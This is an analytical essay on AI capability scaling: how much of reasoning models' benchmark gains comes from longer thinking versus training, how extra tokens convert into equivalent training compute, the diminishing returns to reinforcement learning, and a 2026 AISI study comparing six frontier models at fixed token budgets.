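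Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI mentions as a source of uncertainty. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used the same data to correct for this. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of its output tokens, drew a straight line through them, and read off the score at the number of tokens Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The fixed-budget gain is the difference between that score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own. The remaining increase along the line is the longer-thinking gain.

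On MATH level 5, scores rose 6 points at a fixed budget and another 28 with longer thinking, which used up to 30 times as many tokens. The two gains were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, and 4 and 45 on mock AIME. By this measure, longer thinking accounted for 82% of the improvement on MATH level 5, 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on mock AIME.

The fixed-budget gain is a small difference between a measured score and a point on an extrapolated line, so the shape of the line matters. Ord notes that an S-curve would probably be more accurate near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, a page of benchmark results, has the end-point scores needed for a rough test. The test assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking used 2.5 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fits an S-curve through two points on Ord's line, one at that token count and one at the longest thinking budget, and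 extends the curve back to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's token count.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, longest thinking | Fixed-budget + longer-thinking gain, straight line | The same, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 57% | 91% | 6 + 28 | 1 + 33 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55% | 79% | 9 + 15 | 8 + 16 |
| Mock AIME | 8% | 58% | 4 + 45 | 8 + 42 |

(The mock AIME totals differ by a point because of rounding.) The S-curve doubles the fixed-budget gain on mock AIME and nearly eliminates it on MATH. The MATH figure is less certain because it ranges from about 0 to 3 points, depending on whether the version without thinking used three times or twice the tokens. Ord also tried S-curves on mock AIME and found that the longer-thinking gain stayed much larger. The individual numbers are sensitive to the assumptions, but on all three tests the fixed-budget gain is smaller than the longer-thinking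 gain with either curve shape.

The fixed-budget gain can be converted to a CEG using log-odds, without knowing the slope of Epoch AI's curve. On GPQA Diamond, the rise from 55% to 64% is a third of the rise from 55% to 79% in log-odds. If the whole rise is worth a factor of 10 in training compute, a third of it is worth 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. The same calculation gives 1.1 to 1.3 on MATH and 1.5 to 1.9 on mock AIME, depending on the shape of the line. Even if the whole gain were worth a factor of 100, the top of Epoch AI's range, these equal-token CEGs would be only about 1.1 to 4.6.

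That gain is much smaller than the headline figure of 10, but it was measured with the new model at the old model's usual output length, where reasoning training has little chance to help. Comparing the models at the longer length would require a score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 30 times its normal tokens, and neither Epoch AI nor Ord has one. The closest evidence is that GPT-4o gained about four points on AIME from a vote among 64 answers. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet likewise gained four points, training alone would add four to eight points on mock AIME, extra tokens alone would add four, and the remaining 40 or so would require both.

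Ord accepts that the training taught the model to use long chains of thought productively, but argues that the user still has to pay for the tokens on every question. The 92% is a fair measure of how much of the score is lost if the user won't pay for longer answers. It should not be read as the share of the score Anthropic could have achieved by running the old model for longer.

### Converting tokens into training compute

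Another way to remove the effect of longer answers from the CEG is to estimate how much training compute the extra tokens would normally replace. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version of the essay that interprets o1's chart, Ord estimates that inference compute has to grow roughly 1,000-fold to match the effect of a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute. Since 1,000^(2/3) = 100, multiplying the tokens by k is roughly equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by k^(2/3). Reinforcement learning has a different, less favourable rate.

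For 30 times the tokens, that is 30^(2/3), or about 9.7. Dividing a CEG of 10 by 9.7 leaves 1.03. On these figures, the extra inference compute would be expected to produce almost all of the gain, with reasoning training adding practically nothing. Neither Epoch AI nor Ord makes this calculation, and it warrants a good deal of scepticism.

The number of extra tokens is one uncertainty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's token use rose two to three times without extended thinking and a further 10 to 20 times with it, for a total increase of 20 to 60 times. The extra tokens would then be worth 7 to 15 times the training compute, leaving a factor of 1.4 if they are worth 7 times and 0.7 if they are worth 15. The increase may have been smaller for o1, which used roughly nine times as many tokens per GPQA question as GPT-4o in the trial by Balachandran and colleagues. At Ord's rate, nine times the tokens is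 worth about 4.3 times the training compute, which reduces o1's CEG on GPQA from 9 to about 2.1. This is close to the equal-token figure for Claude on GPQA, though the agreement is partly luck, because o1 may have used a different thinking setting in Epoch AI's tests.

### Where the exchange rate comes from

Ord credits the rule to two sources, neither of which studied reasoning models. One is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), the paper behind the earlier comment that search "asymptotes hard". Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so Jones could vary both the training and the size of the search. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times as much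 compute during play. If that rate holds for a second tenfold increase, 100 times the training replaces 15 × 15 = 225 times the inference, well short of 1,000.

The other source is a 2023 Epoch AI report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table of trade-offs, which differ greatly by technique. When answers are hard to check, repeated sampling can replace a tenfold increase in training compute with about a 28-fold increase in inference compute, which is close to Ord's rule. When answers are easy to check, it can replace up to a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, but this takes a million-fold increase in inference compute. In the search method that AlphaZero uses, the two kinds of compute trade one for one. Villalobos and Atkinson's general rule is that ten times the training compute replaces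 somewhat more than ten times the inference compute.

Ord previously read the same two sources more generously, writing in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times the inference is often worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. At those rates, 30 times the tokens would be worth 5.5 to 30 times the training compute.

A more recent test, in Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), includes reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. One group needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times as many tokens, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14.

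These are the results of applying each rate to a CEG of 10 and a 30-fold increase in tokens:

| Basis for the rate | Inference that replaces 10× training | Training value of 30× tokens | Left of a CEG of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's rule, 1,000× for 100× | 32× | 9.7× | 1.0× |
| Hex | 15× | 18× | 0.6× |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 28× | 10× | 1.0× |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 100× | 5.5× | 1.8× |
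| GPQA Diamond, rate as stated | 25× | 11× | 0.9× |
| GPQA Diamond, from the token counts | 14× | 19× | 0.5× |

Every rate in the table removes most of the CEG, and several bring it below 1. A result below 1 would mean that the new model got less out of its extra tokens than the rate predicts. Reasoning training is unlikely to have made these models worse, so such results suggest that the rates overstate what extra tokens are worth here.

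### Why the rate may not transfer

Inference compute probably looks more useful in Hex than it would in language tasks. The program can work out from the rules exactly which position follows each move, so its search never gets the consequences wrong. Jones also trained every network with the search running, so even the least trained ones were learning to work with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had no comparable training in using a long chain of thought.

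The Epoch AI table has no figure for chain of thought, the technique closest to what reasoning models do. Villalobos and Atkinson marked it "NA" because a model normally either reasons step by step or doesn't, so there was no range of budgets to measure. The rate for repeated sampling applies only up to about 28 times the inference compute when checking answers is expensive, so a 30-fold increase is just beyond its limit.

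Ruiloba Portilla's comparison at least uses language models on a relevant test, but it compares different models at whatever lengths they used. Models with more training compute may also be newer and have better training methods, so the comparison may attribute the effect of those methods to compute. The amount of training compute that extra tokens can replace also varies between tasks. OpenAI released two open models called gpt-oss on the same day, and the larger took nine times the training compute of the smaller. The larger gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller gained more on tau2-bench, a test for agents. On harder tasks, extra tokens seem to be a poor substitute for training.

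A more basic difficulty is that subtracting the value of the tokens assumes the older model could have used them at the stated rate, and the equal-cost trials suggest that it often couldn't. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off beyond some number of tokens in every period examined, and past that point no exchange rate applies. A commenter on *How well does RL scale* raises the same objection using Grok 4, an xAI reasoning model that had a great deal of reinforcement learning. The commenter asks whether a version with only pre-training could match it if given 100 times the inference compute. Ord doesn't predict in his reply that it would, and returns to the cost of longer chains of thought.

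In a 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI likewise says that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute, including many of the long software tasks used by the evaluation group METR. For those tasks, the right figure to subtract is zero, because the tokens would not have helped the older model.

So the figure of about 1 that accounts for inference compute is best read as a lower estimate. It would be right if older models could use extra tokens as effectively as game-playing programs use extra search. The calculation is still useful against the opposite error of treating the CEG of 10 as if OpenAI had found a tenfold increase in training compute that required no extra inference compute.

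### Paying once or paying for every answer

Even where 30 times the tokens and ten times the training compute give the same score, their costs differ. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1.01 times as much to train in total as their base models, but 30 times as much to run at full length.

Whether a reasoning model or a larger model uses less total compute depends on how much people use it. Let T be the compute used to train the older model and I the compute it uses to answer questions over its lifetime. A model with ten times the training compute would take 10T to train. Under the usual scaling rule, it would also be about 3.2 times as large, so answering the same questions would take 3.2I. The reasoning model takes about T to train and 30I to run, so it uses less compute in total if I is less than about a third of T.

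Epoch AI's essay on allocating compute argues that developers should spend roughly equal amounts on training and inference. If T and I were equal, the bigger model would need 13T in total and the reasoning model 31T. Reasoning would therefore take more compute to reach the same score if a company gave every user the longest possible answers. In practice, most questions don't need 30 times the tokens, and a user with a few hard problems can pay for extra reasoning on those alone. Reasoning also made the higher scores available without the delay and risk of a tenfold larger training run. For a laboratory that wants to find out what its model can do on a benchmark, the CEG of 10 took almost no extra compute.

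### The rate of progress in training efficiency

Whether a CEG of 10 is above trend depends on how fast other improvements were already reducing the compute needed for a given score. An older estimate, based on pre-training up to 2023, is that the compute needed fell by a factor of about three each year. An estimate from December 2025 is much higher. It is based on the smallest training compute with which any model released from 2023 to 2025 had reached each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (an average of ten benchmarks), tracked over time. A weighted average of the trends gave a reduction by a factor of about 60 each year, and the median trend gave a factor of 16.

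Reasoning models make both figures harder to interpret. The estimate uses each model's score at its highest thinking setting and counts no inference compute, so a small model that thinks for a long time appears to have been trained very efficiently. In one of its examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B with thinking on beat the earlier Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens. The author argues that inference costs are usually small in absolute terms, so whether a model can do a task at all matters most for judging risk. A critic objected that the trends for different levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. The author's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

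If reasoning training brought a single tenfold reduction during the two and a half years of data, it contributed a factor of about 2.5 per year. As a rough correction, dividing the yearly rates by that factor lowers 60 to 24 and 16 to about 6. The true correction could be larger, because many of the levels have data for much shorter periods, over which a single tenfold reduction would raise the yearly rate by more.

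These rates give very different answers to the question of how many years early the first reasoning models were:

| Yearly reduction in training compute for a given score | CEG of 10 | Equal-token CEG of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 5 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 3 months |

At the older rate of three times a year, the headline gain is a jump of about two years, which is notable for a benchmark with a short history. With tokens held equal, the gain falls to well under a year at any of these rates. The rate of 16 is also partly circular, because it includes the reasoning models that the table is used to evaluate.

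## What further reinforcement learning is worth in thinking tokens

OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning (RL) as o1. The extra training could make a model more accurate at the same answer length, or mostly help it use longer answers, which take more compute to generate. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimated how much extra thinking would produce the same gain as a given increase in RL.

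### From training compute to thinking tokens

In the inference panel of OpenAI's o1 chart, accuracy on AIME rises about 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in thinking. In the training panel, 100 times more RL raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord rounds the ratio of the two slopes to one half.

RL has half the slope of thinking, so it takes twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. If a gain takes x times the thinking, it takes x² times the RL. Ten times the RL therefore gives the same gain as √10, or about 3.2, times the thinking, and 10,000 times the RL gives the same gain as 100 times the thinking.

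The larger figure is sensitive to rounding. If each tenfold increase in RL added 16.5 points, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times the RL instead of 10,000. The smaller figure hardly changes, since ten times the RL would be worth 3.5 times the thinking instead of 3.2.

Ord checked the rule against a chart from OpenAI's o3 launch, which plots accuracy on another version of AIME over four orders of magnitude of training. The first three cover o1 and the last covers o3. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope on the earlier chart. OpenAI's presenters didn't explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI thinks it almost certainly shows RL compute, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's *total* training compute would be unlikely to score 25% on AIME.

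The rule also predicts that o3 would match o1 with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's chart of performance against tokens shows roughly that. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens to match it on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. This comparison is weaker evidence because it fits the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL, and Ord infers that increase from the pattern itself.

Comparing o1 and o3 separates better training from longer answers more reliably than the training panel does. Models often write more as RL proceeds, so part of the rise in the training panel may come from extra thinking. Counting the tokens o1 and o3 use to reach the same score avoids this problem, although o3 may also have started from a better base model. By Epoch AI's count, o3 came out four months after o1. If costs normally fall fourfold each year, and o3's tokens cost no more than o1's, a 3.2-fold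 saving is worth about ten months of progress, which put o3 about six months ahead of trend.

### Why the first increases were cheap

In Ord's illustrative figures, total training compute rose from 1.01 times pre-training compute for o1 to 1.1 times for o3. With about 9% more training compute, OpenAI achieved a gain that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens on every question.

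The table below continues Ord's arithmetic, with pre-training compute set to 1. The last column shows how much inference compute the model would have to use over its lifetime before each tenfold increase in RL saved more compute than it required. This assumes each increase cuts the tokens needed for a given score by 68%, as the rule implies.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase from previous row | Lifetime inference needed to break even |
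|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× | 0.13 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× | 13 |

A company that spends about as much compute on inference as on training would gain a lot from the first increase, nearly break even on the second and lose heavily on the third. The calculation leaves out any value from solving problems that the earlier model couldn't solve at all.

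When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that its RL compute had already caught up with its pre-training compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 to be affordable, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Ord calculated how much more RL compute would be needed to match the gain between successive GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. If 100 times the pre-training is worth 1,000 times the inference, it is worth 1,000,000 times the RL. The calculation squares the inference figure, so it also squares any error in the exchange rate between pre-training and inference, which is doubtful. At the rate Jones found for Hex, RL would have to grow about 50,000 times. Either increase is far more than a company could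 afford once RL makes up half its training budget.

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI had projected a similar limit earlier in 2025 from the amount of RL compute developers were already using. It cites an estimate that the RL for DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20% of the compute used to pre-train the underlying model, and cost about $1 million. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ operations for its RL, under 1% of its pre-training compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10²⁰. But both were first trained on reasoning written by other models, so they may not indicate how much RL compute o1 needed.

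The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ operations in total. If RL compute started at R1's level and grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach that scale in about seven to eleven months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

By Ord's rule, this would be a severe slowdown. RL training that grows tenfold every four months grows a thousandfold in a year, which is worth about 32 times as many thinking tokens. Fourfold growth in a year is worth only twice as many.

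Epoch AI also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of compute, and that experiments to choose training problems and methods could cost much more than the final run. But better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case slower growth in compute would matter less.

### How much the slope depends on the method

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that the data were too limited to rely much on the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had taken the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their compute axes. Denain agreed that longer thinking often seems more efficient than more RL when a model can already solve a task that way. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was such a small part of the budget, and the company's methods had probably improved since.

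Denain's main evidence is a figure in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025). The paper compares RL methods in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Denain reads its best method, ScaleRL, as having more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. If OpenAI had similarly doubled o1's RL slope, ten times the RL would be worth about ten times the thinking tokens instead of three times.

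Khatri and colleagues fitted each training run with this S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the pass rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Most of the tested changes altered the speed of improvement more than the ceiling. One exception was a fix to numerical precision in the model's last layer, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

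These experiments limited most answers to about 12,000 thinking tokens, so the models couldn't keep improving by writing longer answers. That makes them cleaner evidence about training than the o1 chart, but as Denain acknowledges, they used much less compute than o1 or o3. The pass rates also come from held-out mathematics problems in the same collection as the training problems, and these may be easier to improve on than unfamiliar tasks.

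The formula also gives some support to Ord's view that returns will run out. Suppose the possible gain is 40 points and B is 1. The model has then gained 20 points at C_mid, 36 at ten times that compute, and 39.6 at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase past C_mid adds 16 points and the next adds about 3. A better method can make the curve steeper, but the curve still levels off if the model and the set of problems are fixed.

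A straight stretch of the curve is little help in predicting when gains will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter model. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the run trained on mathematics and programming levelled off and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. In June 2026, Microsoft AI described "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of RL steps for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. This shows that a large run can keep improving for a long time, though equal gains require steeply increasing compute.

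Developers can also get more from RL by starting with a better model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a larger model in the ScaleRL experiments overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that in chess, where a program can check every move, returns to RL were steeper after more pre-training. Ord's exchange rate could therefore improve as base models do, even if the RL method stays the same.

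### Training in 2026

AI progress did not visibly slow in 2026. METR's assessment in November was that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Ord had expected only "a bit of slowdown" that year, with appreciable slowing from 2027 (*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, hosted by Toby Tremlett, 2026). He thought companies could still increase RL about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. The 2026 results count against the small slowdown he expected that year, but they can't test his prediction for 2027 onward.

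Some of the best new evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a base model predicts unseen text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on the later RL stage. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan's post gives almost identical losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, between 0.902 and 0.904. Yet the models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Better pretraining can't explain much of that 22-point rise. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of it to RL, but o1 and o3 also used far more thinking tokens than GPT-4o, so the figures don't separate the effect of better training from that of the extra tokens.

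The scores do allow a rough check on the value of RL relative to pre-training. GPT-4.5, which Ord treats as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, scored 137, ten points above GPT-4o. By Ord's rates, a tenfold increase in RL is worth about as much as a 2.2-fold increase in pre-training, which is a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale. That predicts a gain of 3 or 4 points from o1 to o3, but the actual gain was 6.5. RL may have been worth about twice what Ord estimated, although longer answers or a better starting model could explain the difference.

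Ord had also assumed that pre-training had stalled. OpenAI's loss figures support this for the period before his essay. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster in February 2026, at 0.156 a year compared with 0.022 before.

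The acceleration may have a temporary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied its accumulated research and spare computing capacity all at once. Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. If the improvement is real, the 2026 models had a source of progress that Ord's argument left out, so their gains are poor evidence that the returns to RL were better than he thought.

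Anthropic's models also seem to have improved without enormous training runs. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. A year earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that the largest runs exceeded that level. Better methods could therefore have sustained progress while the returns to extra RL compute stayed as poor as Ord estimated.

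The companies may also have scaled up RL at different times. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's recent acceleration was the same RL speedup OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. If so, part of the progress in 2026 came from the early RL increases that Ord had already described, which took little compute.

### Spending in 2026

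Companies also began using RL to shorten answers. *Life After Llama* describes how Meta penalized its Muse Spark model for using too many thinking tokens during RL. In Meta's experiments on AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with fewer tokens, and later began using more tokens again.

Leading models in early 2026 reached roughly similar scores with very different numbers of tokens, according to figures from monkfrom.earth. Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

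Token use can fall more over time than Ord's rule would easily explain. Denain reports that o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Under Ord's rule, achieving this 8.6-fold reduction through RL compute alone would require about 74 times as much RL compute within eight months. OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely improved by then, so more efficient post-training probably contributed, but GPT-5.2 may also be a larger model that does more computation per token.

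## Successive generations at the same token budget

GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with far fewer tokens, but that comparison is of little use for problems o4-mini couldn't solve. For those, it helps to fix the token budget and measure how much more the newer model solves. The best controlled test of this kind comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested three generations of reasoning models from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026.

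### One setup for six models

All six models took the same five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Completes jobs on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes the code of real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves very hard mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
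| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench | Answers difficult medical questions | 100 | 10 million |

Every model ran in the same simple program, which let it alternate between reasoning and using tools where the benchmark allowed tools. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the program stopped it if it kept submitting the same one.

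Each model did five runs of every task in each of two conditions. In one, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that the program had saved its answer.

The token limits cover everything the model reads and writes. An agent re-reads its history at each step, so a run can use ten million tokens while writing only a fraction of them. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's earlier scores from an overlapping set of models on 71 short cybersecurity tasks and one 32-step exercise.

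### Reading two models off one chart

The study plots results as cumulative success curves. For each run i, let sᵢ be its best score and κᵢ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. With N runs, the height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all runs with κᵢ ≤ t.

On most of the benchmarks an answer is either right or wrong, so S(t) is the share of runs that found a right answer within t tokens. Suppose a model makes five runs and three succeed, after 400,000, 2 million and 6 million tokens. S(t) is then 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 10 million. Plotting a second model's curve on the same chart shows the gap between the two models at any budget both have covered, without rerunning either.

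The horizontal axis shows tokens used, which can differ greatly from the allowance. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, models at a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of their allowed thinking tokens. Raising the allowance eightfold added at most about two points.

A cumulative curve can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The curve therefore can't show the harm from overthinking that Zhou and colleagues measured. METR (2026) also points out that an agent expecting to work for a week may start differently from one expecting to work for a day. A model's score after 1 million tokens of a 10-million-token run may therefore be lower than if its limit had been 1 million from the start, though METR doesn't know how large the effect is.

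### What a larger budget adds

McFadyen and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual budget with their own limit. Where the usual budget was a range, they started from the top of it. These are averages over the six models and both conditions:

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Limit in the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
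| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two gains of 0.3 mean different things because the models hardly improved on HealthBench with 600 times the tokens, whereas on SWE-Bench Pro they got less than twice as many, starting from an already very large budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports that going from a starting budget of 1 million tokens to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

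The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the set has only 12 problems, so a 12-point gain amounts to between one and two problems. The gain also varied between models by about 12 points. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model's curve can be higher for several reasons. The model might solve tasks that the older one couldn't, solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solve them in more of its runs. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

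- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which rules out most lucky successes.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens in a typical successful run.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed, counting only tasks within the model's reach.

They then fitted an equation of this form for each benchmark:

outcome = α + β₁ × date + β₂ × ease + β₃ × date × ease.

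A task's ease is how often models in general solve it. Dates run from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so β₁ is the change over the whole period on a task of average difficulty. Efficiency is calculated from the logarithm of the token count, and the results are converted back into percentages here. There are six benchmarks, including the cybersecurity tasks.

| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability |
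|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| Cybersecurity tasks | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach grew on all six benchmarks, and on three (FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks) it grew significantly more on harder tasks. Token use fell clearly on four of the six.

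The token savings could be misleading, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. The savings on these were 60% for the cybersecurity tasks, 39% for TerminalBench, 37% for HealthBench and 22% for SWE-Bench Pro. Too few FrontierMath problems were left to analyse. A 60% saving over about a year means 2.5 times as much work per token. That is less than the fourfold yearly fall in cost that Ord assumed, although his figure also includes cheaper computation.

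Higher token use doesn't fully explain why later models did better, because they usually beat older models at the same budget. At the largest budget on each benchmark, newer models beat older ones in 14 of the 15 possible pairings on TerminalBench, 14 of 15 on FrontierMath, and only 8 of 15 on HealthBench.

Some of the extra reach could come from using fewer tokens rather than from new abilities. If an older model needs 12 million tokens for a task and a newer one needs 8 million, only the newer one can finish within a limit of 10 million, even though both can do the task. The slopes of the curves allow a rough estimate of this effect. On FrontierMath, ten times the budget added about 12 points. Using a third fewer tokens is equivalent to having a budget 1.5 times as large, which at that slope would add about 2 points, while reach grew by 63. The same calculation for TerminalBench also gives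 about 2 points, while reach grew by 25. The comparison is loose because the slopes describe success rates and not reach, but token savings explain only a small part of the change.

It's harder to say whether the older models would have caught up with a much larger budget. On FrontierMath, the curves for Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier than the others, so more tokens probably wouldn't have helped them much. On TerminalBench, all six curves were still rising at 10 million tokens.

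Releases that are close together may differ mainly in efficiency. BestHub's *Can a $10 Million Inference Budget Uncover AI's Real Upper Limit?* summarises a June 2026 essay by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who found that GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.4 at equal tokens, cost or time, but that its lead disappears when both use as much compute as they can. In that case, the newer model reaches the same maximum performance as the older one, but with less compute.

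### What a small budget hides

On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks, newer models' curves also tended to rise more steeply once the models had started to solve tasks. On these benchmarks, the gap between generations therefore tends to widen as the budget grows, so a test that stops early will miss part of it. This resembles the second version of the invented example with models A, B and C, where the new model was on trend at one cent and far above it at a dollar.

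AISI measured how much the choice of budget changes the apparent speed of progress. It estimated the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of skilled human work, that each model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, that length was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in this length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, and a trend 60% steeper would double about every 2.9 months. So on these tasks, progress looks faster when the fixed budget is larger, and fixing the budget doesn't reveal a slower underlying rate.

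The reason seems to be that agents on tight budgets fail the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would take. The token count rose roughly in proportion to that time, although individual tasks varied a lot around the trend. Redwood Research had predicted this relationship using made-up data. It also fits the earlier token-requirement explanation of why accuracy rises so smoothly with the logarithm of the budget.

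The averages also hide some losses. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Whether the test is fair to the older models

The scoring is generous because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. This is equivalent to giving the model a perfect checker, which also inflated the repeated-sampling results. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

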